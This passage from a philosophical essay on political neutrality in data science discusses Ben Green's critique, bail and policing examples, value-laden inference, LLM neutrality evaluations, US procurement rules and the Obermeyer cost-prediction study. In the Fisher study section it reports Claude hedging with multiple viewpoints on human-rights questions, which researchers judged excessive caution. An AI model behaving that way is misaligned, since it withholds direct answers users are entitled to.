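A defender of the value-free ideal could adopt most of this, because it is a method for finding hypotheses and hidden assumptions, and the timetable still determines whether the defendants' explanation is correct. Harding goes further and denies that objectivity requires neutrality. A community whose members share a bias can follow neutral procedures and never notice it, while somebody with a political reason to doubt the consensus might. This is a strong argument for recruiting people with different values, as Menon and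 Stegenga also advise, but it does not support letting anyone's values decide what the timetable shows.

So influence alone does not show that a data scientist's conclusions are biased. Harding adds that a bias can escape the usual checks, which gives practitioners a reason to be suspicious. Whether analysts' backgrounds shift their results is a factual question, and Green offers no measurements of it.

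### Impossible in full, or impossible at all?

Green moves quickly from claiming that neutrality is unachievable to advising data scientists to give it up. Menon and Stegenga's reply, that people can approach an ideal without reaching it, applies here if neutrality comes in degrees.

Green could answer that political neutrality has no degrees. He relies on the philosopher Roberto Unger, who called political neutrality an "illusory and ultimately idolatrous goal". Unger's reason was that no set of institutions can be neutral between different views of what makes a life or a society go well. A court system either detains some people before trial or it does not. No arrangement between the two is closer to neutral than the others, and Weber also held that a middle course has no special scientific standing.

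Unger's claim about institutions is plausible, but it does not extend to estimates. An estimate that three in ten released defendants will miss a hearing favours no conception of the good until somebody decides what to do about it. The team can make its inferences more neutral by reducing the number of bifurcation points, where opposed values lead to incompatible conclusions, but it has no comparable way to become more neutral about whether courts should use its scores.

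### Predictive policing

Green's main example of how attempts at neutrality protect the status quo is predictive policing, in which police use past data to forecast where crimes will happen or who will be involved. Critics often say the data are biased because police have patrolled minority neighbourhoods more heavily and so recorded more crime there. A model trained on those records will tend to send police back to the same neighbourhoods. Green agrees, but he thinks two deeper problems would remain even if a team corrected the data.

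Green argues that racist and classist policies shaped what American police treat as crime. He cites the War on Drugs, quoting an admission attributed to President Nixon's adviser John Ehrlichman that the administration wanted to disrupt Black communities and the anti-war left. He contrasts this with wage theft, in which employers withhold pay they legally owe. According to a 2014 report he cites, wage theft takes more money than all other theft combined, yet the police rarely enforce the law against it. A map of predicted theft based on police records would therefore show burglaries in poor districts but almost no wage theft.

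The other problem is how police respond to a crime forecast, which is useful to them because they can send officers to the predicted location. Green argues that such software could exist only in a society that relies heavily on punishment to prevent disorder. If a neighbourhood needed jobs or drug treatment instead, a more accurate forecast would not show this, and would make sending officers look more scientific. A team that accepts the police's definition of crime and their preferred remedy has adopted a position that many residents would reject, even if it feels that it has stayed out of politics.

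The example works well against data scientists who believe that a client's problem comes to them free of politics. It is less useful as a general proof, because almost every element of the case Green chose is politically controversial. In the earlier version, he extended his conclusion to "all data science". In *Technology Ethics in Action*, he extends it only to "all applied data science". Even that includes a company that predicts when its pumps will fail, where the status quo the team accepts may be as uncontroversial as working pumps.

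Data scientists could also use the kind of inferences that Green distrusts to measure wage theft. A team could compare payroll records with hours worked and estimate how much employers owe. The estimate would threaten the status quo, and employers would accuse the team of political bias. The team could answer them better if it could show that its politics had not affected the estimate.

### Is doing nothing a political position?

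The charge of conservatism depends on Green's claim that reform is no more political than resisting reform or not acting, because resistance and inaction both preserve existing systems. This is partly right, since people often notice the politics of a proposal to change the courts but overlook the politics of leaving them alone.

But if every failure to act counted as support, everyone would support nearly everything. A data scientist in Lisbon who studies crop disease has done nothing about bail in New York or thousands of other policies around the world, but it would be strange to say that this person endorses them all. Inaction is better evidence of support when someone has the power, and some duty, to change a policy, as when a judge could stop a court from using a faulty score but lets it continue.

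Green can reply that the people he is criticising are not bystanders. The team working on reoffending accepted a contract, and courts will use what it builds. He says that data scientists did not create the institutions they work with, but are responsible for choosing how to interact with them. This reply succeeds for practitioners who build and deploy systems, because they are already acting. It would take a separate argument to show that a colleague who has no part in the project and prefers not to comment on it has a duty to speak.

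Being politically active doesn't make an inaccurate picture of neutrality true, either. Trying to be neutral about what the evidence shows is compatible with upsetting the status quo, and is sometimes the most effective way to do it. Du Bois defended neutral science as a means to reform. Green praises projects that used new algorithmic methods to find racial bias in police behaviour, and careful inference helped those researchers challenge the police.

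If a city has banned facial recognition, a data scientist who declines to take sides helps, on Green's account, to preserve the ban. Green's definition of "conservative" allows for this, so calling neutrality conservative is not yet a criticism. The criticism depends on his further claim that neutrality in the face of injustice reinforces that injustice. Applying that claim requires judging that a particular arrangement is unjust, and people who disagree about whether bail is just will disagree about whether neutrality on bail is harmful.

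Green also thinks neutrality favours the powerful because people more readily see them as neutral. He cites feminist scholars who argue that people associate neutrality with a masculine perspective and dismiss the testimony of Black women in particular as partisan. When members of marginalised groups criticise a scientific finding, others may treat them as a special interest, while the scientists who produced it rarely face the same suspicion. If this is right, a public defender and a prosecutor could make equally well-supported objections to the tool, and only the public defender's would sound political. Supporters of neutrality can reply that this is a failure to apply the ideal fairly. Green would answer that people who have seen a standard applied unfairly for generations have good reason to distrust a new promise to apply it fairly.

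### "We should not let the perfect be the enemy of the good"

As a last, practical defence, the sceptic admits that nobody is neutral but says that data science can make modest improvements, and that it would be foolish to delay them while people argue about the ideal society.

Green replies that data scientists have not worked out what they mean by "good". Universities, conferences and companies run programmes in data science for "social good", but he found almost no attempts to define the term and only one definition, on Investopedia, a financial education website. The label covers projects with conflicting aims. Some are meant to make the police more accountable or provide alternatives to prison, while others help the police classify gang crimes. The earlier version describes a centre at the University of Southern California that justified a project on "adversarial groups" by citing terrorist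 organisations such as ISIS, but its only publication from the project was on Los Angeles street gangs and relied on police data that Green calls notoriously biased.

Green also argues that small improvements can lead in different directions. The social philosopher André Gorz distinguished "reformist" reforms, which stay within the limits of an existing system, from "non-reformist" ones, which are based on what people need and what would have to change to provide it. Either kind can be small, but Green thinks data scientists almost always propose reformist reforms because they are trained to make a given system more accurate or efficient.

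He compares their strategy to a greedy algorithm, a procedure that always takes the step with the largest immediate gain. A walker in fog who only steps uphill will stop at the top of the nearest hill, even if there is a mountain across the valley, because reaching the mountain would require going down first.

Green's main example is bail. Many American courts require defendants to pay to go home before trial, so poor people stay in jail while richer people leave. One proposed reform would replace the payment with a risk assessment, a statistical estimate of how likely the defendant is to miss court or be rearrested. Another would end both cash bail and pretrial detention. Supporters of risk assessments accept that courts should detain some people before trial and want to select them better, while supporters of abolition reject pretrial detention itself. No measure of accuracy or fairness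 can settle that disagreement. Some reformers have changed their minds, including the Pretrial Justice Institute, which had long championed risk assessments but announced in February 2020 that they could no longer be part of its solution.

The most useful part of this argument is its advice to compare a tool with other alternatives, not only with current practice. Showing that a tool is better than cash bail does not show that it is better than sending defendants text-message reminders or releasing nearly all of them. People who reject the rest of Green's essay could accept this advice, because good evaluation ordinarily requires such comparisons.

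The comparison with greedy algorithms is less convincing. Programmers who abandon a greedy method still know what they are trying to maximise, and can go back if a search fails. Reformers disagree about the goal, and people can suffer while conditions are worse. If a legislature rejects a risk assessment because it hopes to abolish pretrial detention, and abolition never comes, some people will have stayed in jail who would have been released under the assessment. Green believes that risk assessments make abolition harder by making detention seem more respectable. That political prediction may be true in some states and false in others, and he concedes that data science has no rigorous method for assessing how such interventions affect society.

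### Green's own politics

If every claim reflects the interests of the person who makes it, so does Green's. That alone does not make his argument refute itself, because he never says that influence makes a claim false or that he is free of it. He states his politics in the essay's title, which is the kind of candour Haraway's standard requires.

But Green also needs readers with different politics to believe his facts. In the earlier version he argues that ending pretrial detention is achievable, citing a survey in which 71% of New York voters supported ending pretrial jail for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies. In another, 46% of voters nationwide supported ending cash bail and 24% opposed it. The surveys came from FWD.us, which campaigns for criminal justice reform, and Data for Progress, a progressive polling organisation. A sceptical reader will want to know whether the pollsters'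 politics affected the questions or the sample. The pollsters' openness about their values would not help unless the reader could also check that those values had not produced the numbers. Green's case for political commitment therefore depends in places on other people's inferences being neutral.

He asks data scientists to act on principles they have stated, and to debate those principles with people who hold different ones. He does not expect them to have an answer to every political question, and he does not think they should all share one political vision, an idea he calls wildly unrealistic.

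These qualifications leave a gap between the two halves of the essay. In the first half, Green argues that practitioners are political actors and should admit it. In the second, he describes how they can pursue social justice, which he understands, following the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins, as an organised effort to end oppression. A data scientist who openly favours longer prison sentences would meet the first half's demand for openness while opposing the goal of the second. Green's reasons for rejecting neutrality do not show that this person is wrong. To show that, Green would need a moral argument about punishment, but he mostly assumes that his readers already agree with him.

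### Four stages of reform

Green sets out four stages through which data scientists might come to practise differently. The first is interest, when they start working on social problems, perhaps in a university clinic that helps activists or government agencies. The second is reflection, when contact with real institutions leads them to question their assumptions. Green acknowledges that reflecting before acting would be more responsible, but says in his experience people usually begin with the work.

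In the third stage, applications, data scientists use existing methods for different purposes. One group used machine learning to predict which police officers would be involved in incidents such as racial profiling or improper use of force. Others have tried to identify people at risk of violence so that social services, rather than the police, can reach them. Green sees this stage as limited because researchers can do such work without ever stating their politics, and because current methods represent social context badly. He also worries that a small group of experts, even with good intentions, would still be shaping society without public control.

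The last stage, practice, is meant to address that concern. In the earlier version, Green describes a dilemma for all designers: trying to be neutral may entrench the status quo, while becoming advocates imposes their values on others. He proposes letting the people a system affects help design it and decide whether it should be built at all. He mentions participatory budgeting, city laws that give residents control over surveillance technology, and people's councils that could hold data scientists to account. He also wants journals and conferences to reward work that improves people's lives even if it isn't technically novel, and he supports technology workers who organise against contracts they consider harmful. Individual refusal achieves little. When two data scientists at AT&T declined to work on a project for ethical reasons, the company excused them and gave the work to others.

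Participation eases the dilemma but does not remove it. The people affected by a tool that predicts reoffending include defendants, their families, victims of crime and residents of the neighbourhoods where released people will live, and they want different things. Somebody has to decide whom to invite and what to do when they disagree. If data scientists make these decisions, they impose their values earlier in the process.

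### From *Data Science as Political Action* to *Algorithmic Realism*

MIT Press published Green's *Algorithmic Realism* in October 2026. Guillaud (2026), in *Pour un réalisme algorithmique*, describes the book as a manual and not an essay. Green (2026) explains in *Ben Green on Algorithmic Realism* that he wrote it because data scientists who accepted his criticisms kept asking him what to do instead.

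The book criticizes "algorithmic formalism", the habit of judging algorithms by their mathematical properties. Green had developed the idea with the legal scholar Salomé Viljoen (Green and Viljoen 2020). They treated objectivity and neutrality as one of formalism's three orientations, but granted that formalism is often reasonable, even valuable, for traditional work on algorithms. The alternative, algorithmic realism, is to judge an algorithm by what happens when people use it.

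Green's own projects show why he thinks the difference matters. Before his doctorate, he helped build a model for the city of Memphis that predicted which properties needed investment. In an interview with Hendrix (2026) in *A Data Science Playbook for Social Justice*, he recalls that the web platform stopped working soon after the team handed it over, because the city lacked the staff to maintain it. The city also lacked the money to repair or demolish the buildings the model identified, and better predictions would not have solved either problem.

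A project with Boston's emergency medical service went better. The service wanted its ambulances to arrive faster, and the obvious task for a data scientist was to position them more efficiently. According to Guillaud, Green found that most of the trips were not necessarily for emergency medical care. Many callers needed social services, which ambulance crews were providing without being equipped to. These calls were concentrated in a few neighbourhoods and peaked in the late afternoon and early evening. Green and the service proposed a separate community assistance team, which gave these callers better care and freed ambulances for medical emergencies.

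The book turns such lessons into a workflow that runs from identifying a problem to retiring the algorithm. In Green's undated, pre-publication slides for *Algorithmic Realism*, a project begins with diagnosing the problem and considering possible reforms, and the question of whether data science has a role comes only later. The slides also replace "political neutrality" with "political agonism", the view that political conflict is permanent and legitimate, and that people should conduct it openly instead of looking for a technical answer that ends it.

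So the book keeps the essay's rejection of neutrality but puts more weight on results than on declaring political commitments. Green also says he has regained some optimism about technology, though a more cautious kind, and gives examples of tools worth building, such as ones that protect low-income renters from landlord harassment.

Judging algorithms by their impact makes accurate inference more important to Green's programme. Somebody has to measure the impact, and the people most eager to do so will often be those who hoped the project would succeed. Values determine whether Boston should care more about response times or about the people who call for help with addiction. But a supporter and an opponent of the city's new team should be able to agree, using the same dispatch records, on whether it made ambulances faster.

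## The view that values can be managed and neutrality approximated

Many philosophers of science agree with Green that nobody can remove values from research, but they do not think every use of values is acceptable. On their view, a team's concern for defendants can make it more careful about what it claims, but that concern can't decide what the court records show. People who hold this third view have to explain which uses of values are acceptable, and whose values should count in those cases.

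### Values as reasons for caution

In *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), Douglas separates two roles that values can play. A value has a direct role when it is itself a reason for a choice. It has an indirect role when it only affects how much evidence someone demands before making the choice. Douglas allows direct roles when scientists decide what to study and which methods are ethical. When they interpret data and draw conclusions, she allows only indirect roles.

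Ratti and Russo, in *Science and Values*, retell her example of a scientist who has to judge whether an air pollutant is toxic. Wrongly calling it toxic would lead to needless regulation, while wrongly calling it safe would make people ill. How sure the scientist needs to be depends on how bad each mistake would be. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk. Values therefore help to set the standard of proof, but they are not evidence about whether the pollutant is toxic.

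Suppose the reoffending team wants to report that its tool is as accurate for women as for men. The error rates look similar, but its test records include only 150 women. The team thinks a false claim of equal accuracy would put some women in jail needlessly, so it won't make the claim until it has tested the tool on several hundred more women. Douglas's rule permits this. Now suppose the larger test shows that the tool makes more mistakes about women, but the team reports equal accuracy anyway because it expects the tool to replace cash bail, which it considers worse. The rule forbids this even if the team is right about cash bail. It also forbids a less blatant version, in which the team discards forty of the women's records as unreliable because the tool did badly on them.

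One way to tell the two roles apart is to ask what would happen if the evidence improved. With ten thousand women in the test, people who feared different mistakes would reach the same conclusion, so an indirect influence weakens as uncertainty falls. But a preference for replacing cash bail would be just as strong with ten thousand women as with 150. A team that lets such a preference settle the question has no reason to collect evidence.

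Douglas and the defenders of neutrality are closer here than they seem. Menon and Stegenga would treat a disagreement over how many women are enough as a bifurcation point and, like Douglas, would want more data. But Douglas thinks a team that must decide before the data arrive should consider who a mistake would harm.

Douglas's rule is easy to get round. A vendor that doesn't want its tool found harmful can say after every new study that the evidence of harm is not yet strong enough. It never treats its profits as evidence, but it gets nearly the same result as if it had. Douglas could object that the vendor cares too much about profit and too little about prisoners, but her distinction between direct and indirect roles concerns only how people use their values, not which values they hold.

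The rule also does not cover values that nobody used as a reason. Ratti and Russo argue that concepts and methods can promote values regardless of what their users intend. For a long time, mainstream economists did not count housewives' work as labour. An economist who accepted that definition could estimate the size of the workforce with integrity and still make the work of millions of women look unimportant.

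### Longino on criticism

In *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990), Helen Longino argues that data support a hypothesis only in combination with background assumptions, such as the reoffending team's hidden assumption that arrests are a sign of crime. Values can enter through such assumptions, so Longino treats objectivity as a property of communities. On her account, a community is more objective the better its members are at criticising one another.

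She sets four conditions, which she restated in *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002). The community needs recognised venues for criticism, such as journals that publish it as readily as new results. It also needs uptake, meaning that people's views change over time in response to the criticism. Critics and their targets need shared public standards to appeal to. The last condition is "tempered equality" of intellectual authority, which means that wealth and rank should not determine whose arguments others take seriously, though a person's knowledge and record may.

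Machine learning meets these conditions unevenly. Researchers have conferences, public code and shared benchmarks, so anyone with enough computing power can challenge a claim about a model's performance. They do much less to test claims about what the performance is good for. Kou (2024), in *From Model Performance to Claim*, imagines a paper that reports 95% accuracy at identifying misinformation and adds that the model will reduce human moderators' workload. If another group reruns the code and also gets 95%, it has confirmed only the claim about accuracy. Kou cites an analysis of a hundred papers from leading machine-learning conferences, which found that researchers seldom argued in detail for the social benefits they mentioned and that only two papers mentioned possible negative effects.

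Kou proposes holding researchers accountable for their social claims as well as their numbers. This fits Longino's account well, because value-laden assumptions in social claims are the most likely to escape criticism. But publishing more information does not guarantee uptake, and Kou notes that few researchers adopt the many transparency measures already available.

Longino's conditions are more useful for judging a field than for advising a team. A company that tests its own product in private has no venue for outside criticism, and a team that publishes everything may still have to release its tool before anyone responds. The conditions also do not exclude people with ugly values. Someone who thinks that poor defendants deserve less protection would be entitled to have that view considered, and Longino has to rely on other people, including poor defendants, to expose what is wrong with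 the argument.

### Whose values should a team use?

Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several ways to choose the values that Douglas's rule permits. The simplest is disclosure. The reoffending team could state that it weighted one needless detention the same as two missed crimes, so that readers with other priorities could make allowances. But most readers can't do this. A judge who learns about the two-to-one weighting, for example, has no way to recalculate a defendant's score with a different one. Disclosure may not protect even people who understand it. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that politically biased language models can influence people's political decisions even when those people know about the bias.

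The team could instead take its values from a democratic source, such as a statute, a survey or a citizens' panel. This answers the complaint that unelected experts are making policy. But majorities can be unfair to minorities, and people accused of crimes are an especially unpopular minority. Legislators also rarely vote on anything as specific as the relative weight of two kinds of error, so the team would often have to guess what they wanted.

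A third proposal is to involve the people the tool affects. Defendants may know things that neither the team nor the voters do, such as that the court sends notices to old addresses. The main weakness, which Green's proposals for participation share, is that the team's own values can still influence the process through its choice of whom to invite.

Finally, the team could present several defensible analyses and let readers choose. This resembles Du Bois's advice to report every hypothesis that the evidence allows. The approach quickly becomes unwieldy, since five choices with three reasonable options each produce 243 analyses. Somebody also has to decide which options are reasonable, and that can be the most contentious judgement.

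The best choice depends on who will use the results. A statistical agency can publish several analyses, because researchers and journalists will compare them. A court needs one rule that applies to everybody. That is a good reason for the legislature to set the rule, and to consult defendants first.

### Eight approximations of political neutrality

Companies that make large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are making the clearest current attempt to build neutrality into a product. People ask these models about abortion, immigration and elections, and the companies say the models should not take sides. This is closest to neutrality of stance, applied to a product instead of a person. It can conflict with neutrality of inference. If the evidence on a question strongly favours one party, a model that gives both parties equal credit misreports the evidence.

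In a paper for ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, Fisher and colleagues argue that nobody can fully achieve political neutrality, which they define as not favouring some political viewpoints over others. Like Weber, they deny that a middle course is neutral, and like Green, they think that taking no position still favours somebody. They add that the ideal of neutrality itself favours some values, such as tolerance and civility. Neutrality is also technically difficult because people with opinions produce the training data and rate the models' answers. Since the answers are partly random, a model that was neutral on average could still give a particular user a biased answer.

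Green took a similar argument as a reason to give up on neutrality. Fisher and colleagues instead follow the philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", and propose eight ways to approximate it. Four apply to a single answer. A model can refuse to answer, avoid the question by offering related information, present all the reasonable viewpoints, or give a biased answer and label it as biased. Three apply to a whole system. It can treat all users and topics alike ("uniform neutrality"), mirror each user's own leanings ("reflective neutrality"), or come with a public description of its biases, perhaps in the style of a nutrition label. The last applies to the whole market, where many systems with different biases could balance one another.

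Each technique has drawbacks. If a user asks how much of a budget should go to schools and the model's response gives only the current share, 30%, the user might take this as an endorsement of that figure. Presenting every reasonable viewpoint requires deciding which ones are reasonable, and can make a weak view look as credible as a strong one. The paper compares the techniques on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and the user's freedom to choose, and none does well on all five.

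The list also raises a problem for approximating neutrality. Uniform neutrality means giving a socialist and a libertarian the same answer, while reflective neutrality means giving them different ones. A developer who gets closer to one moves away from the other, so they can't approximate both at once. Neutrality may come in degrees once somebody has chosen which kind to pursue, but that choice depends on whether the developer cares more about a common source of information or about each user's autonomy.

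Fisher and colleagues had to make such choices when they tested several models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They decided which kinds of question a model should answer directly and which called for one of their techniques. They wanted several viewpoints on ordinary political controversies, but direct answers to 48 questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. GPT-4o answered 64.6% of the human rights questions directly. Claude gave several viewpoints on 68.8% of them, which the researchers counted as excessive caution. Drawing the line between settled rights and open controversies is a moral judgement, even if most people would probably agree that a chatbot need not be even-handed about slavery. The researchers acknowledge that their targets were subjective.

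### Neutrality as balanced approval

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, May 2026) leaves more of the judging to the public by defining the neutral answer to a controversial question as the one that achieves "maximum equal approval" from people on opposing sides.

By this definition, a neutral answer must lie on the Pareto frontier, meaning that nobody could make it more acceptable to one side without making it less acceptable to the other. Among the answers on the frontier, the neutral one is the one that the two sides approve of most equally. This is the answer with the smallest value of |s₁(x, y) − s₂(x, y)|, where s₁(x, y) and s₂(x, y) are the two groups' average approval of answer y to question x. Without the frontier requirement, a model that refused every question might count as neutral because both sides disapproved of it equally.

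The researchers chose 20 issues on which Americans disagree about values, such as abortion and gun control, and collected ten questions on each. The questions were based on Reddit posts and ranged from neutral to strongly partisan. The researchers then generated eight answers to each question, 1,600 in all. Five were the default answers of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama. GPT also wrote one answer from each side's point of view and a "balanced" answer, which contained a short paragraph for each side and a sentence acknowledging that reasonable people disagree.

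The researchers recruited 7,434 participants in the United States. Each participant gave their own position on four of the issues, read one answer on each issue without knowing which model had written it, and rated their agreement with seven statements about each answer, such as "I approve of this AI response". The researchers converted the resulting 208,152 ratings to a scale on which 0 means strong disagreement, 0.5 is the midpoint and 0.75 means "agree".

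| Answer | Average approval, conservative side | Average approval, liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT, conservative | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, liberal | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |

The balanced answer came closest to maximum equal approval on 12 of the 20 issues, and, surprisingly, people approved of it almost as much as an answer that took their side. Four of the five default answers were more popular with liberals. Both sides approved of Grok's answers almost equally, but these reached the frontier on only one issue because other answers usually pleased both sides more.

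These results are good evidence that people who disagree about a policy can often accept the same answer about it. But the acceptance is mild, since an average of 0.68 is below "agree", and there were some strong objections that the averages don't show. On abortion, approval among conservatives was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for the one that took their side. One participant rejected the balanced answer on school vouchers because "There are not two sides of this coin".

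That participant had noticed that the definition makes a value judgement by giving opposing sides equal weight whatever the merits of their positions. Stray and colleagues defend this on the grounds that neutrality maintains trust, and they think a source that everyone trusts is better than rival sources for rival camps. They accept that there are good arguments for models that advocate a cause, and they don't claim that every model should be neutral.

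The definition also depends on who is in the groups. A survey of American voters in 1850 could have found the answer about slavery that slaveholders and their opponents disliked least, without asking anyone who was enslaved. The formula extends to more than two groups, but someone has to choose them. Approval is also a poor guide to accuracy, since both sides may like a false answer. Stray and colleagues expect the need to satisfy opponents to encourage factual answers, but their study could not show this because they deliberately chose questions of value over questions of fact.

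### How Anthropic and OpenAI measure political bias

The companies that build the models mostly use other models to judge them. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The two requests in each pair take opposing political perspectives, for instance on Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. A version of Claude checks whether the model helped equally with both, with similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. It separately records refusals and whether the answers acknowledge opposing views.

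On the main measure, even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. The companies that make these models all have an interest in such results. Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic was advertising its neutrality just as the Trump administration intensified its campaign against "woke AI". Because Claude had graded its own answers as well as the other models', Anthropic repeated part of the test with GPT-5 as the grader. The two graders agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time and disagreed most about Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers in which one sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked, so the disagreement was partly about what counts as even-handed.

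Anthropic's measure reflects a judgement that opposing requests deserve equal treatment. This is attractive when the disagreement is about values, but when it is about facts, a model may have to exaggerate the weaker case to offer equally strong evidence for both sides. Anthropic also wants Claude to be accurate and to present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, which requires somebody to decide where a consensus exists.

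OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, covering 100 topics in five versions each, from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. A GPT-5 model scores the answers from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased, and checks for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, expressing political opinions as the model's own, covering one side selectively, and refusing to engage without good reason. OpenAI found little bias on neutral or slightly slanted questions and a moderate amount on charged ones. Charged liberal questions had the largest effect. Its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors.

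OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers show signs of political bias. This figure is less impressive than it sounds because the total includes answers on topics such as recipes and spreadsheets. OpenAI itself attributes the low figure partly to how rarely people ask politically slanted questions.

OpenAI treats one-sided coverage as a fault only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist", so its definition depends on what the company considers legitimate. Even the example answers it wrote to illustrate its standard and used to check the grader did not score a perfect zero. OpenAI also counts an unjustified refusal as bias, whereas Fisher and colleagues list refusal among their approximations of neutrality. A model that declined to discuss abortion could therefore count as more neutral under Fisher and colleagues' account but more biased under OpenAI's.

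Stray and colleagues criticise the companies' tests for being proprietary and opaque, for relying on a single liberal–conservative scale and for not asking people what they think of the answers. The first complaint is unfair to Anthropic, which published its questions and its instructions to the grader. The last is more serious, because a company can design a rubric on which its model does well but has less control over whether conservatives feel that the model treats them fairly. Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, and two co-authors did ask people. The Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that users overwhelmingly saw some of the most popular models as left-leaning, though a small change in the models' instructions made many of them seem more neutral.

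### The US order on "ideological neutrality"

In July 2025 President Trump issued an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that made neutrality a condition of selling language models to the US government. The order, quoted in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026), has two principles. Under "truth-seeking", models must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", they must be nonpartisan and must not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

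The order's value judgement is unusually visible because the only dogma named in that passage is one that Trump's opponents tend to support. A neutral rule could have named examples from both parties or from neither. The White House Office of Management and Budget later left the example out of the principles in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), its memo telling agencies how to carry out the order.

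The neutrality principle bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. This exception is a form of disclosure and has the same weakness, since a user may see a bias and still be influenced by it. The word "intentionally" also limits the rule to what Ward would call motives. If a model leans to the left because of the text it learned from, without anyone planning it, the developer has arguably not broken the rule, but the model is still not neutral.

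The OMB memo gave agencies until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Agencies must ask vendors for documents such as a summary of the model's training and known risks, and must give staff a way to report answers that violate the principles. They may also request the results of the vendor's bias tests. Hickok (2026) criticised the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

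Turning the principles into a contract was difficult. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, published a draft clause in March 2026 that still named DEI as an example. According to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*, the June draft dropped the example but was stricter, because it required contractors to "ensure" that their models complied instead of making commercial efforts to do so.

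Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the final version drops the ban on partisan or ideological judgements and most references to the "unbiased AI principles". Contractors must use "reasonable efforts" to make their models prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. Jessica Tillipman, an expert on government procurement law, welcomed the changes. In *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), she attributes them to the original requirement being technically and contractually unworkable. The clause took effect on October 19, 2026. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that formal rulemaking will follow.

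The order remains in force, and not all other agencies have softened their language. On October 20 the Pentagon gave its purchasing staff template contract terms for enforcing the principles and reminded them that compliance is mandatory, though Harper notes that staff can adapt the wording to each purchase.

Even GSA's milder clause lets the government test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend their use at any time. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that she doesn't know exactly what the phrase means and that people could interpret it very differently. For example, if a model mentions racial disparities in an answer about prisons, the contractor could see this as relevant evidence, while the official running the test could see it as ideology.

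## Whether choosing and defining the problem already breaks neutrality

In many data-science projects, nobody has a question that a computer could answer until the team writes one. Arguments about whether a model's answers are neutral don't cover this step. Both sides of the dispute over neutrality accept, as Weber did, that values influence which problems researchers take on. They disagree about whether this makes the science less neutral. Defenders of the value-free ideal think it doesn't, because the ideal applies only once researchers have settled on a question. Critics reply that by then researchers may already have made the most important political choices.

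The defenders' position is strongest when choosing a problem means choosing a topic, such as malaria instead of baldness. In machine learning, choosing a problem also means choosing the quantity the model will predict, and people often treat that quantity as if it were what they wanted to know.

*Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) divides problem definition into three main decisions. A team selects a prediction target, the inputs used to predict it, and the "prediction universe", meaning the people or cases the model covers. For example, a bank that wants to know who is creditworthy might predict the probability that a borrower will miss a payment. It could instead predict how much profit each borrower will bring in, which would favour some people who often pay late and owe extra fees. The bank can use its records to estimate how likely a missed payment is, but not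 to determine which of these is the right meaning of "creditworthy".

### Predicting cost instead of illness

The best-known example comes from American healthcare. Many health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so the organisers use algorithms to find the patients who would benefit most. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million people in the United States each year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used algorithm at a large academic hospital.

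The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients. The algorithm used a year of each patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs, to predict the patient's total medical costs for the following year. It did not use race. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

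The algorithm predicted costs about equally accurately for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 on average and White patients $4,995. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

This happened because the health system spent, on average, $1,801 less per year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Every patient in the study had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other likely reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments or taking time off work, distrust of the healthcare system, and differences in how doctors treat Black patients. Someone who needs care and doesn't get it costs very little, so even a perfectly accurate cost model would give that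 person a low score.

The study's most famous figure, that removing the bias would raise the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%, is accurate but comes from a simulation. The researchers repeatedly replaced a healthier White patient above the 97th percentile with a sicker Black patient below it, until the next pair were equally healthy. They made no swaps in the other direction, and they used patients' actual illnesses, which a real model would have to predict.

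In a separate experiment, researchers trained three models in the same way on the same hospital's data, changing only what each model predicted. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

| What the model predicted | Share of all costs these patients incurred | Share of all active chronic conditions they had | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
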